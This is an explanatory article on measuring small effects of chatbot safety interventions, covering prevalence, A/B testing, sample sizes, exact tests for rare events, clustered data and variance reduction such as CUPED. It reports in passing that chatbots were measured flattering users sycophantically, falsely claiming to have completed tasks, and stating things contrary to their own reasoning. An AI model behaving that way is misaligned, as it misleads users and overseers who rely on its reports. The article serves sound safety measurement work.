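# Measuring small effects of safety interventions in noisy deployment data

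## Why safety measures move deployment metrics only slightly

A safety intervention is a change a developer makes to a product to reduce the harm it does in use. A chatbot's developer can change the model itself or the system around it. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes both kinds of change. The company trained its model to recognize distress, routed sensitive conversations to safer models, widened access to crisis hotlines and added reminders to take breaks. For its chatbot Claude, Anthropic also uses a system prompt (standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation) and a classifier, a small model that scans conversations for signs of suicidal thinking and triggers a banner with crisis resources. Social media platforms remove posts and put warning covers over disturbing images.

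Once such a change is live, the developer looks for its effect in deployment data, the records a product accumulates as people use it. The overall figures often barely move even when the intervention works as intended, and the reasons are mostly arithmetic.

### What deployment data consist of

Deployment data in its rawest form is a log of messages, replies and times. A developer can sample the logs and have a person or a language model label each item as a violation or not. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They had another OpenAI model check the last reply in each of about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 series models for 20 kinds of misbehavior. Users supply more data when they report a reply or press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Developers can also measure retention, the share of users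 who come back after a week or a month, without anyone having to judge the replies.

Feedback and retention data are easy to collect in large amounts, but they track what users like, and users sometimes like what harms them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for Claude conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. In the feedback data, users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for this at a rate above the baseline. OpenAI met the same problem in April 2025, when it tested a model update on a small number of users, saw that they liked it, and released it. The update was sycophantic, flattering users and validating their doubts and anger. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after release, and acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the test had lacked the right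 signals to catch the fault. Evidence about harm therefore has to come mainly from graded samples.

### Reading a difference between two groups

The basic quantity in a graded sample is prevalence, the share of turns (single model replies), views or users in which a defined bad event occurs. Meta's *Prevalence* defines it for Facebook and Instagram as views of violating content divided by all views. A prevalence of 0.18% to 0.20% means 18 to 20 violating views in every 10,000.

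A developer can test whether an intervention lowers prevalence by running a randomized experiment, or A/B test. The experiment randomly assigns each user to one of two groups, or arms, and only one arm gets the intervention. Suppose graders label 100,000 turns from each arm and find 40 bad turns without the intervention and 30 with it. The absolute effect is a fall of 10 per 100,000. The relative effect is that fall divided by the rate without the intervention, here 25%. Deng, Knoblich and Lu (2018) favor the relative form in *Applying the Delta Method in Metric Analytics*, a guide from Microsoft's experimentation work, because an absolute difference is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the metric.

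The 25% reduction could be due to chance. The standard error measures how far an estimate typically differs from the true value by chance. With rare, independent events and arms of equal size, the standard error of the difference in counts is close to the square root of the total number of events, which here is √70, or about 8.4. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, so it runs from a fall of 26 per 100,000 to a rise of 6. If the developer repeated the experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true effect. This interval is compatible with an intervention that prevents more than half of the bad turns and with one that prevents none. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the intervention did nothing. Here it is about 0.23, far above the customary threshold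 of 0.05.

Random assignment allows a causal reading. Both arms get similar proportions of heavy users, people in crisis and speakers of each language, and a news story that changes what people ask about affects both arms at once. Any difference between the arms therefore comes from the intervention or from chance, and the standard error measures how much difference chance typically produces.

Comparisons between successive models lack this protection. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, which was trained with new material against sycophancy in relationship advice, had half its predecessor's sycophancy rate on that topic. Anthropic did not claim that the material caused the drop, because many other things had changed between the two models and there was no version of Opus 4.7 trained without it.

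### Why the total hardly changes

Most of the harms that developers track are rare. Williams and colleagues found unsafe assistance with self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 turns of GPT-5.4, extremist content in 4.6 and hateful content in 39.0. The most common of their 20 categories, in which the model presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise, occurred in 322.3 of every 100,000 turns, or about 0.3%. The 20 rates sum to about 1,444 per 100,000. An intervention that eliminated every self-harm failure would reduce that sum to about 1,441, a drop of about 0.26%. Rare harms can still affect many conversations. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorting a user's sense of reality in 0.076% of conversations, and calculated that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily.

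Many interventions also affect only a small part of what people do with a product. Anthropic found that about 6% of Claude conversations sought personal guidance, 12% of those concerned relationships, and Claude was sycophantic in 25% of the relationship conversations. Sycophantic conversations about relationships therefore made up about 0.18% of all conversations. If the halving that Anthropic observed with a new model held in everyday use, it would change 9 conversations in 10,000. That assumption is generous, because the comparison came from a stress test in which the new model had to continue old conversations that had already gone wrong. In the data of Sharma and colleagues, software development made up about 40% of conversations, and fewer than 1% of those showed moderate or severe potential for distortion, against roughly 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle. A measure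 aimed at personal advice does not change the programming conversations, but they still count in the denominator and dilute its measured effect.

Earlier safeguards have usually also dealt with the easy cases. Meta's prevalence figure counts the views that its existing enforcement failed to prevent, so a new measure can only reduce what remains. Anthropic's tests of single messages about suicide and self-harm show how little room for improvement can be left. On requests with a clear risk, Claude Opus 4.1 responded appropriately 97.2% of the time and the later Opus 4.5 98.6%. This halved the failures but raised the score by only 1.4 percentage points, and a perfect successor could add only another 1.4. In longer conversations, where the danger emerges gradually, the same two models scored 56% and 86%, so the remaining gains were mostly in these harder cases. By July 2026, Anthropic described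 Claude Opus 5 as comparable to Opus 4.8 across its evaluations of harmlessness and user wellbeing.

This third explanation has limits, because a new model can do worse than its predecessor on a given problem, which leaves plenty for new safeguards to remove. Williams and colleagues recorded sexual content that broke OpenAI's rules at 53.0 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.1, 88.7 for GPT-5.2 and 110.2 for GPT-5.4.

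### Two meanings of "small"

People call an effect small in two situations. An intervention may reduce a common event by one or two percent, or it may sharply reduce a very rare one. For example, OpenAI estimated that its work on sensitive conversations had cut undesired replies by 65% to 80%, in conversations that account for a few hundredths of a percent of messages.

Changes of similar absolute size can differ greatly in how easy they are to detect. The production rates for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 illustrate this, although both changes are increases and neither is the effect of a known intervention. Extremist content rose from 0.8 to 4.6 turns per 100,000, more than fivefold, while false claims to have completed a task rose from 256.0 to 259.1, about 1%. In absolute terms the rises are nearly equal, at 3.8 and 3.1 turns per 100,000. The samples held roughly 200,000 conversations for GPT-5.2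 and 700,000 for GPT-5.4, which implies a standard error of about 1 per 100,000 for the difference in extremist content and about 13 for the difference in false claims. Chance alone would rarely produce the rise in extremist content but could easily produce the rise in false claims.

For a rare event, then, the difficulty is to collect enough cases at all. For a slight change in a common event, cases are abundant, but the sample must be enormous and the measurement very steady, since a grader that became 1% stricter would produce the same movement. The noise comes from four places:

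- **Chance:** where a developer expects 40 bad turns, counts of 34 or 46 are unremarkable.
- **Differences between users:** a few people can account for many of the bad events, and the result then depends on which arm they land in.
- **Changes in use over time:** Williams and colleagues found that the median variation in misbehavior rates during one model's deployment exceeded the median change from one model to the next, though updates to system prompts muddied the comparison.
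- **Grader error:** even the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies on mental health for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

### Turns, conversations and users

A rate also depends on what the developer counts. OpenAI estimated that possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages but among 0.07% of users active in a given week. The share of users can be higher because a single message with such signs is enough for a user to be counted.

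Whether an intervention seems to work can depend on the unit of measurement. If a model would have given ten harmful replies in a conversation and a filter blocks all but the first, harmful turns fall by 90%. But the number of conversations with a harmful turn and the number of users who saw one stay the same.

The two ways of averaging can even point in opposite directions. Nie, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Dealing With Ratio Metrics in A/B Testing*, a study from the online marketplace eBay, constructed an example with two users in each arm, one from each of two segments, such as phone and desktop users:

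| | Without the change | With the change |
|---|---|---|
| User in segment 1 | 200 of 300 (67%) | 20 of 24 (83%) |
| User in segment 2 | 10 of 30 (33%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| All observations pooled | 64% | 54% |
| Average of the two users | 50% | 67% |

In both segments, the rate is higher with the change, and the average over users rises by 17 percentage points. But the pooled rate falls by 10 points because most observations in the changed arm come from the segment where the rate is low. Nie and colleagues treat such a contradiction as a sign that the segments need separate analysis. Both averages are valid, but the pooled rate measures how often the product shows the behavior, while the average over users gives a person with 24 observations the same weight as one with 200.

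Units matter for the standard error as well. Developers normally randomize by user, so that nobody switches between versions, and then often analyze turns. Turns from one person resemble each other. As *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) warns, an analyst who treats them as independent will understate the variance, the square of the standard error. Deng and colleagues give a formula for the simplest case, in which every user contributes the same number of observations, *m*, with the same spread. The variance is then larger than for independent observations by the factor

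1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*,

where *ρ* is the correlation between two observations from the same user. With 20 turns per user and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, and the standard error grows by 70%. In the example of 40 and 30 bad turns, the interval would stretch from a fall of 38 per 100,000 to a rise of 18. Real users differ widely in how much they write, so Deng and colleagues recommend the delta method, an approximation that works from each user's total and number of observations and does not need equal numbers.

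### What the developer wants to know

A developer wants to learn from these data whether the intervention works, how large its effect is, and how much it worsens ordinary use. In the example where bad turns fall from 40 to 30 per 100,000, showing that the intervention works requires a margin of error below 10 per 100,000, so that the interval around the estimated fall excludes zero. Telling a 25% reduction from a 10% reduction requires a margin below 6 per 100,000.

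Safety interventions can also block harmless use, which makes up most of the traffic. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* puts wrongful removals at about one in ten of all removals, and at fewer than one in 1,000 of all pieces of content. In Anthropic's tests, recent Claude models refused at most 0.075% of harmless requests related to suicide and self-harm. Even rates this low can be large relative to the benefit. If the intervention in the example also blocked one harmless turn in 1,000, it would block about 100 harmless turns per 100,000 to prevent 10 bad ones. A loss of that size would barely change satisfaction scores or retention, so finding "no significant change" in them does not rule it out. The developer has to decide beforehand how large a loss would be unacceptable, and then collect enough data on harmless use for the confidence interval to exclude it.

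## How many events a comparison needs

A developer can calculate before an experiment how many turns to grade. The number depends on how variable the outcome is, how small an effect the developer wants to detect, and how often the test may err. By convention, analysts accept a false alarm in 5% of experiments where the intervention has no effect, and they aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the chosen size. Statisticians call this chance of detection the power of the test.

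### The sample size rule

Suppose each arm has *n* independent observations with variance *σ*², and the intervention changes the average by *δ*. Each arm's average has variance *σ*²/*n*, so the difference between the two has variance 2*σ*²/*n*. Its standard error *s* is the square root of that. A result is significant if the estimated difference lies more than 1.96*s* from zero. If the developer repeated the experiment many times, the estimates would scatter around *δ* in a bell curve, the normal distribution, with 80% of them above *δ* − 0.84*s*. The test has 80% power when that point falls exactly on the threshold:

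*δ* − 0.84*s* = 1.96*s*, so *δ* = 2.80*s*.

Squaring both sides and replacing *s*² by 2*σ*²/*n* gives the number of observations for each arm:

*n* ≈ 15.7 × *σ*²/*δ*².

*All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing*, written by data scientists at Apple, rounds the constant to 16 and calls the result a widely adopted rule of thumb. Twitter's *Bucket size estimation for A/B experiments* derives a formula from the same assumptions of arms of equal size, equal variances and 80% power. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so detecting an effect half as large takes four times the data.

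The rule becomes simpler for a rare yes-or-no event. If the event has probability *p*, its variance is *p*(1 − *p*), which is almost exactly *p* when *p* is small. A relative reduction *r* is an absolute change of *rp*. Putting both into the rule gives *n* ≈ 15.7/(*r*²*p*), and multiplying by *p* gives the number of events the developer should expect in the control arm, the one without the intervention:

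events in the control arm ≈ 15.7/*r*².

The required number of events does not depend on the prevalence. A developer who wants to detect a halving needs about 63 bad turns in the control arm, whether those come from twenty thousand turns or two million. *Variance and significance in large-scale online services* (Unofficial Google Data Science Blog, 2016) explains this through the relative error of an average, which is the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) divided by √*n*. For a rare event the coefficient of variation is about 1/√*p*, so the relative error is one divided by the square root of the number of events, and more traffic reduces it only by adding events. The relative error is 10% with 100 events and 1% with 10,000.

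### Two rates from real traffic

Williams and colleagues published GPT-5.4 rates as different as 3.7 self-harm failures and 322.3 fabricated facts per 100,000 turns, but they did not include sample size calculations. The figures below come from putting their rates into the formula, assuming that turns are independent and the grader makes no mistakes.

| Reduction to detect | Bad turns needed in the control arm | Graded turns per arm, self-harm | Graded turns per arm, fabricated facts |
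|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 63 | 1.7 million | 19,000 |
| 25% | 251 | 6.8 million | 78,000 |
| 10% | 1,570 | 42 million | 490,000 |
| 5% | 6,280 | 170 million | 1.9 million |

The numbers in the self-harm column are 87 times those in the other column at every effect size, because self-harm failures are 87 times rarer. OpenAI graded about 700,000 turns of GPT-5.4. A test for a 10% drop in self-harm failures would need about 60 times that many turns in each arm.

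Often the sample size is fixed. The developer can then solve the formula for *r* to find the minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest effect that the study would detect with the stated power. With 700,000 graded turns per arm, the control arm should contain about 2,256 fabricated facts, so the minimum detectable reduction is √(15.7/2,256), or about 8%. The control arm should contain only about 26 self-harm failures, so the minimum detectable reduction in those failures is about 78%.

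That last figure is somewhat too high. The formula uses the control arm's variance for both arms, but an intervention that removes most of the events also removes most of the variance in its own arm. Allowing for this lowers the minimum detectable reduction to about 64%. With an exact test, described below, the minimum is roughly two-thirds. The correction matters much less for small effects. It lowers the number of events needed to detect a 10% reduction from 1,570 to 1,490.

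All these figures assume arms of equal size, which make the most efficient use of a fixed number of observations. A developer who believes that a safety measure works may not want to withhold it from half of all users. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* shows that power depends on the total sample multiplied by *f*(1 − *f*), where *f* is one arm's share. A split of 10% to 90% therefore needs 2.8 times as many observations in total as an even split. On a large service, where grading is usually scarcer than traffic, the developer can avoid most of the extra grading by labeling equal numbers of turns from both arms, as long as the smaller arm has enough of them.

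### When there are only a few events

The derivation assumed that estimates follow a bell curve, which works well for an average over many events but not for a handful. Small counts have a lopsided distribution because a count cannot fall below zero. The usual standard error also depends on the count itself, so when the sample contains no events, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a point.

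Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of language models to check how often a 95% interval based on the central limit theorem (CLT), the result that justifies the bell curve, contained the true success rate. They drew the true rates uniformly between 0 and 1. With 100 observations, the interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. That shortfall is mild, and their advice concerns samples below a few hundred. For rare events, the interval can miss the true rate much more often, even with a far larger sample. At GPT-5.2's rate of extremist content, 0.8 per 100,000 turns, a sample of 100,000 turns would contain no cases about 45% of the time, and the interval would then run from zero to zero and miss the true rate.

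Bowyer and colleagues recommend two alternative intervals for a single rate. The Wilson interval contains every candidate rate that a test does not reject, where the test computes the standard error from the candidate rate instead of the observed rate. A Bayesian interval treats all rates as equally plausible at first, then updates on the data. A third method, the Clopper-Pearson interval, guarantees at least 95% coverage but is usually wider than necessary. After zero events in 100,000 turns, all three give nearly the same upper limit, 3.7 or 3.8 per 100,000.

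The oldest exact method for comparing two arms starts with the total number of events. If the arms are equally large and the intervention does nothing, each event is equally likely to come from either arm, like a fair coin toss. Suppose the control arm has four bad turns and the other arm has none. The probability that all four events fall in the same arm is 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%, and that is the p-value. The normal approximation gives a standard error of √4 = 2 for the difference of 4, hence a p-value of 0.046, so a developer using it would report a significant effect from only four events. Under the exact method, no result with fewer than six events in total can reach the 5% threshold. Fisher's exact test applies the same idea to events among a known number of turns, and it gives almost the same answer when events are rare.

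"Exact" here has a particular meaning. Fay and Hunsberger (2019), in *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem*, reserve the word for tests whose false alarm rate never exceeds the stated level. It can be well below that level, because counts come in whole numbers and the p-value moves in jumps, and the caution costs power. Several alternatives recover some of it:

- Boschloo's test computes Fisher's p-value for every possible pair of counts. It then finds how probable a value as small as the observed one really is, at whichever common rate makes this most probable. It is still exact, and more powerful than Fisher's test.
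- The mid-p version of Fisher's test counts only half the probability of the observed result. It gives up the guarantee, though in one set of 3,125 situations that Fay and Hunsberger cite, its false alarm rate typically stayed at or below 5% in 90% to 95% of them.
- The E-test, which Krishnamoorthy and Thomson (2004) proposed in *A more powerful test for comparing two Poisson means*, estimates the common rate from the pooled data. It then adds up the probabilities of all pairs of counts that differ at least as much, relative to their standard error, as the observed pair. For counts of 0 and 3 it gives a p-value of 0.088, against 0.25 for the coin-toss method, and for 2 and 6 it gives 0.175 against 0.289.

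Two analysts can reach opposite conclusions from the same data by using different valid methods. In *Testing the Ratio of Two Poisson Rates*, Fay (2022) compares groups of similar size with 2 and 9 events. Doubling the smaller tail probability gives a p-value of 0.050, just above the threshold. The standard Fisher function in the statistics program R defines "extreme" differently and gives 0.033, although the confidence interval it prints with this p-value includes equal rates. A developer who expects few events should therefore specify the test before seeing the counts. Fay and Hunsberger recommend methods with equal error on both sides of the interval, since people nearly always want to know the direction of an effect.

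Using an exact method changes the planned size of a study less than it changes the test result. Pena (2012) found that sizing a study by the exact conditional test guarantees the power but uses more units than necessary, while the normal approximation uses fewer and usually comes close to the intended power. Krishnamoorthy and Thomson rework a study of aircraft components designed for 90% power. The approximate calculation gave 1,950 flying hours for the larger fleet, which provides 88.9% power. The coin-toss method needs 2,026 hours and the E-test 1,886. These differences of a few percent are small compared with the fourfold increase needed when the effect is halved.

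### Many turns from one user

Every calculation so far has treated turns as independent. With *m* turns per user and a correlation of *ρ* between them, the variance is larger by the factor given earlier, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, called the design effect. Each turn contributes its own variance plus *ρ* times that variance for each of the user's other *m* − 1 turns. The effective sample size is the number of turns divided by the design effect. For a rare event, *ρ* is roughly the probability that a second turn from the same user is bad, given that the first one was.

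Suppose the 700,000 graded turns in each arm come from 70,000 users with ten turns each, and *ρ* is 0.05. The factor is 1.45, and the effective sample is about 483,000 turns. The minimum detectable reduction rises from 8% to 10% for fabricated facts, and from 64–78% to 74–94% for self-harm. Grading ten times as many turns from the same people, 7 million per arm, would raise the effective sample only to about 1.2 million. With 70,000 users, it could never exceed 70,000/0.05, or 1.4 million, however many turns were graded. For the same grading effort, labeling one or two turns from each of many users gives a larger effective sample than reading whole histories. Grading one reply per conversation, as Williams and colleagues did, removes the correlation within conversations, but one user can have several conversations. They calculated their error bars with the formula for independent turns, so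 the bars may be somewhat too narrow.

The delta method, which allows for unequal numbers of turns, treats the rate per turn as a ratio of two averages over users, bad turns per user divided by turns per user. Let user *i* have *Sᵢ* bad turns among *Nᵢ* turns, let *R* be the overall rate, and let there be *k* users with *N̄* turns on average. Then

variance of the rate ≈ variance of (*Sᵢ* − *R* × *Nᵢ*) / (*k* × *N̄*²).

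The quantity in parentheses is the number of bad turns a user has beyond what the average rate predicts for their number of turns. It varies most when a few heavy users have rates far from the average. Deng and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 1,000 groups of very unequal size. The true standard error of the rate was 0.00895. On average, the delta method estimated it at 0.00908 and the formula for independent observations at 0.00522. They also note that unequal group sizes by themselves reduce power.

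The same calculation works for planning, with *Sᵢ* and *Nᵢ* taken from past logs. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* illustrates it with five shoppers who made between one and ten visits each. Under the formula for independent data, detecting a rise of five percentage points in the share of visits that end in a purchase requires 1,440 visits per arm. The delta method gives 949 users, who would make about 3,986 visits. In one of Apple's experiments, the correction lengthened the planned duration from one week to four. The past data has to cover a period as long as the planned experiment, because users accumulate turns over time, which increases the effect of the correlation.

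Ignoring the correlation also produces false alarms. In the Apple simulations, users' purchase rates varied moderately around 60%. When a change had no effect, analysts who sized and tested the experiment as if visits were independent would have found a significant effect in 11.4% of experiments averaging five visits per user, and in 26% of those averaging twenty. The nominal false-positive rate was 5%.

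Rare events and clustered data together are the hardest case. The delta method still relies on a normal approximation, now over users, and exact tests assume independent events. Bowyer and colleagues knew of no readily available conventional method for small clustered samples. In their simulations, only a Bayesian model that gave each cluster its own success rate achieved the right coverage. If the experiment randomized users, a simple alternative is to count the users who had at least one bad turn. Each user then contributes a single yes or no, the users are independent, and Fisher's test applies. But this tests whether fewer users have any bad turns, so an intervention that prevents only second and third bad turns would show no effect.

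### What a non-significant result leaves open

In the earlier example with 100,000 turns per arm, an intervention reduced bad turns from 40 to 30. If those are the true expected counts, the test has about 22% power, so nearly four out of five such experiments would find no significant effect even though the intervention prevents a quarter of bad turns. Detecting the effect reliably would take about 550,000 turns per arm. Similarly, with 700,000 turns per arm for self-harm, an intervention that halved the failures would produce a significant result only about half the time.

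A non-significant result from such a test is therefore poor evidence that the intervention failed. The confidence interval is much more informative. Suppose the control arm has 26 self-harm failures and the intervention arm has 16. The exact p-value is about 0.16, and the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 70% to a rise of about 20%. A developer who reports "no effect" discards a result that is compatible both with preventing most of the failures and with making matters slightly worse. In Fay's example of 2 and 9 events, the interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.02 (a fall of 98%) to 1.00 (no change).

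An observed effect can be significant even if it is smaller than the minimum detectable effect, because the minimum detectable effect refers to the true effect, not the estimate. At 80% power, the threshold for significance is about 0.7 times the minimum detectable effect (1.96/2.80). For fabricated facts, with 700,000 turns per arm, an observed drop of about 6% would be enough. With 26 self-harm failures in the control arm, the intervention arm must have 12 or fewer, a drop of at least 54%. An intervention that truly prevents 30% of these failures can therefore reach significance in this comparison only if the estimate is too high.

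Ruling out an effect of a given size takes as many events as detecting it. If the intervention has no effect, a developer needs about 1,570 events in each arm for an 80% chance of ruling out a 10% reduction. Ruling out a 10% rise in wrongly refused requests takes the same number.

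## Adjusting for data from before the experiment

Under the sample size rule, *n* ≈ 15.7 × *σ*²/*δ*², a developer can detect a smaller effect by collecting more observations or reducing the variance *σ*². Some of the variance in user data is predictable from earlier data. A person who sent 200 messages last month will probably send many this month too, whichever arm they are in. If the analyst subtracts what the earlier data predicted, only the unpredictable part can obscure the effect.

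*Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the version of this idea that is now standard in the industry. It is called CUPED, for "controlled experiment using pre-experiment data".

### How CUPED works

Let *Yᵢ* be the outcome for user *i* during the experiment. Let *Xᵢ* be a covariate, a quantity known before the experiment began, usually the same metric over an earlier period. The analyst replaces each outcome with

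adjusted *Yᵢ* = *Yᵢ* − *θ*(*Xᵢ* − *X̄*),

where *X̄* is the average of the covariate over both arms and *θ* is a number the analyst chooses. The difference between the arms then becomes the difference in *Y* minus *θ* times the difference in *X*. Suppose users with a new safety filter send 0.30 more messages a week than users without it, but they already sent 0.20 more before the experiment. With *θ* = 0.8, the adjusted difference is 0.30 − 0.8 × 0.20 = 0.14.

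Random assignment makes the expected difference in *X* zero, so for any fixed *θ* the adjusted difference still equals the true effect on average. The choice of *θ* affects only the variance, which for one user is

*σ_Y*² − 2*θ* Cov(*X*, *Y*) + *θ*²*σ_X*².

Cov(*X*, *Y*) is the covariance, which measures how far *X* and *Y* move together. Setting the derivative with respect to *θ* to zero gives the best choice, *θ* = Cov(*X*, *Y*)/*σ_X*². This is the slope of the regression line of *Y* on *X*. Putting it back into the variance leaves

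*σ_Y*² − Cov(*X*, *Y*)²/*σ_X*² = *σ_Y*²(1 − *ρ*²).

Here *ρ* is the correlation between a user's covariate and outcome, whereas in the design effect it was the correlation between two turns from the same user. The required sample shrinks by the same factor as the variance, so a correlation of 0.5 reduces the number of users needed by 25%, and a correlation of 0.9 reduces it by 81%. The width of a confidence interval shrinks with the square root of the variance, so halving the variance makes the interval only 29% narrower.

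On Bing's experimentation system, CUPED cut the variance by about 50%, so an experiment could reach the same power with half the users or in half the time. By the formula above, a 50% reduction corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7 between the earlier data and the outcome.

Reported gains vary widely. Microsoft's *Deep Dive Into Variance Reduction* measures the gain as a multiplier on traffic, 1/(1 − *ρ*²) for a single covariate. In a 12-week sample of week-long experiments, more than 68% of the metrics on one part of a product had a multiplier of 1.05 or less, so adjusting barely helped them. On another part of the same product, more than 55% of metrics had a multiplier above 1.2. Etsy's *Reducing experiment duration with predicted control variates* reports that the online marketplace's first version of CUPED reduced variance by 7% on average and by about 30% at most. Etsy attributes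 part of the spread to the metric, since a person's visits are steadier over time than their purchases. In Masoero, Hains and McQueen's *Leveraging covariate adjustments at scale in online A/B testing*, a study of 100 Amazon experiments, adjustment removed more variance in longer analyses, where customers' behavior was more stable.

### Freedman's objection and Lin's reply

CUPED is a form of regression adjustment, which statisticians have used since the 1930s. Miller (2022) explains the connection in *You Can’t Spell CUPED Without Frisch-Waugh-Lovell*. A CUPED analyst regresses the outcome on the covariate, then compares the residuals (the parts of the outcome the regression did not predict) between the arms. In large samples, a single regression of the outcome on the covariate and an indicator for the treated arm gives an equivalent test. The criticisms of regression adjustment therefore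 apply to CUPED too.

In *On Regression Adjustments in Experiments with Several Treatments*, Freedman (2008) objected that randomization does not justify the regression model. The model assumes that a treatment shifts everyone's outcome by the same amount and that outcomes depend linearly on the covariate. Freedman instead used a framework from the statistician Jerzy Neyman, in which each person has a fixed outcome under each treatment and only the assignment is random. In that framework the regression estimate is biased, though the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of people. Freedman constructed a six-person trial in which treatment B raised the outcome by 1 compared with treatment A, but the average regression estimate over all possible assignments was a fall of 1.39.

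That bias shrinks as the sample grows, but two other problems remain. The usual formula for the standard error can be wrong in either direction. In one of Freedman's examples, the true variance was 6/*n* but the formula gave 8/*n*. When he changed the spread of outcomes under a third treatment, the true variance was still 6/*n* but the formula gave 5/*n*. Adjustment can also make the estimate less precise than a plain comparison of averages.

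Lin (2013), in *Agnostic Notes on Regression Adjustments to Experimental Data*, replied that in sufficiently large samples these problems are minor or easy to fix. Robust standard errors, which do not assume equal variance for everyone, are valid or slightly too large. In large samples, adjustment cannot worsen precision if the analyst fits a separate slope in each arm. With two arms of equal size, the same is true of a single common slope.

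Lin uses an example to show how arm size affects adjustment with a common slope. The covariate's slope is 10 in arm A and 2 in arm B, and by chance A's average covariate is one unit below the overall average. If the arms are equally large, B's average is one unit above it. The ideal correction then adds 10 to A's outcome and subtracts 2 from B's, which changes the difference by 12. A common slope of 6 gives the same change, because the two covariate averages are two units apart. But if A has nine times as many users as B, B's average is nine units above the overall average. The ideal correction then changes the difference by 10 + 9 × 2 = 28, while the common slope is about 9.2 and, over a gap of ten units, changes it by 92.

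This matters to a developer who withholds a safety measure from only 10% of users. An intervention that prevents 2% of bad turns hardly changes the slope, so the two versions nearly agree. One that prevents half of them may also halve the slope. CUPED matches Lin's estimator if the analyst averages the two arms' slopes, weighting each by the *other* arm's share of users, as Microsoft does. In the unequal example this gives 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 10 = 2.8 instead of 9.2.

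Lin still agreed with Freedman that researchers should present the unadjusted averages first. An analyst who tries several covariates can keep the one that gives the result they like best, and this can easily move an effect that is small and near the threshold of significance across it. Choosing the covariate before the experiment prevents this.

### Machine-learned predictions

The best covariate is the most accurate available prediction of the outcome, which may not be last month's value of the metric. Li (2020), in *Improving Experimental Power through Control Using Predictions as Covariate (CUPAC)*, describes how the delivery company DoorDash trained a model to predict delivery times from information such as restaurants' past preparation times and the expected travel time, then used the predictions as the covariate. This shortened DoorDash's tests by more than 25% at the same power. In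 simulations, the tests needed nearly 40% less time than with no adjustment and 15% to 20% less than with other adjustments. When Etsy moved from CUPED with three features to CUPAC with more than a hundred, its average variance reduction rose from 7% to 27%. Reductions for individual metrics and experiments ranged from 2% to 77%.

A flexible model trained on the experiment's own data can overfit, which means it may partly memorize the outcomes it should predict. Meta's *Improving experiment precision with machine learning* (2021) presents MLRATE, which avoids this by splitting the sample. The analyst predicts each user's outcome with a model trained only on other users, then enters the predictions as a covariate in a linear regression. Meta tested MLRATE on 48 metrics in A/A tests, in which both arms get the same product. On average, the variance was over 70% lower than for a plain difference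 in averages and about 19% lower than when adjusting for the earlier value of the same metric. Most of the benefit came from the simple adjustment, although some metrics gained much more from machine learning.

Guo, Coey and colleagues (2021) showed in *Machine Learning for Variance Reduction in Online Experiments* that in large samples MLRATE's variance never exceeds that of the plain difference, however bad the predictions are. The final regression estimates how much weight to give the predictions, and that weight is close to zero when they are useless.

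### Language models as predictors

A language model can read material that is hard to turn into columns of numbers, such as survey answers or past conversations, and predict what a person will do. Its predictions are often biased. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of using such predictions. Two of the tests were survey experiments with 600 participants each, in which GPT-5.4 predicted each person's choice from a long profile of their earlier answers.

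The "digital twin" approach uses the model's prediction in place of the outcome a person would have had in the other arm. In the experiment on green energy, the actual difference between the arms was +0.25, but the digital twin estimate was −0.20. A second approach subtracts the full prediction from the outcome and corrects for the average error, which is the same as fixing *θ* at 1. This introduces no bias, but by the variance formula above, it reduces the variance only if the covariance exceeds half the variance of the predictions. In the experiment on organ donation, where predictions and outcomes had a correlation of only 0.13, the second approach raised the variance by 36%.

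Ordinary regression adjustment, which estimates *θ* from the data, had neither problem. It lowered the variance by 2% for organ donation and 14% for green energy. Arbour and colleagues conclude that analysts need no new estimator. A prediction made without seeing the person's outcome or assignment is a covariate like age, and remains a valid one even if the model is systematically wrong.

*Can Language Models Boost the Power of Randomized Experiments Without Statistical Bias?* (Ruan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more elaborate method, CALM. It starts from an estimator that already adjusts for structured data such as age and education. It then takes each language-model prediction and subtracts the average prediction for people with the same structured data. The remainder averages zero within each group, so predictions that are consistently too high for one group do not bias the estimate.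 CALM multiplies the remainder by a weight with the same form as CUPED's *θ*, calculated separately for each arm and group. In simulations based on a trial of mobile apps for depression, CALM had lower variance than the other methods tested.

The two papers disagree about the simple approach of adding the predictions as plain covariates. Ruan and colleagues found that doing this in their comparison methods could produce intervals that contained the true effect too rarely. Part of the difference is in how they obtain the predictions. CALM's prompts can include examples from the trial, which makes the predictions depend on other participants' outcomes and on one another. Ruan and colleagues handle this by averaging over many randomly drawn sets of examples. Arbour and colleagues used predictions made without such examples, and they too require sample splitting for models trained on the trial's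 outcomes.

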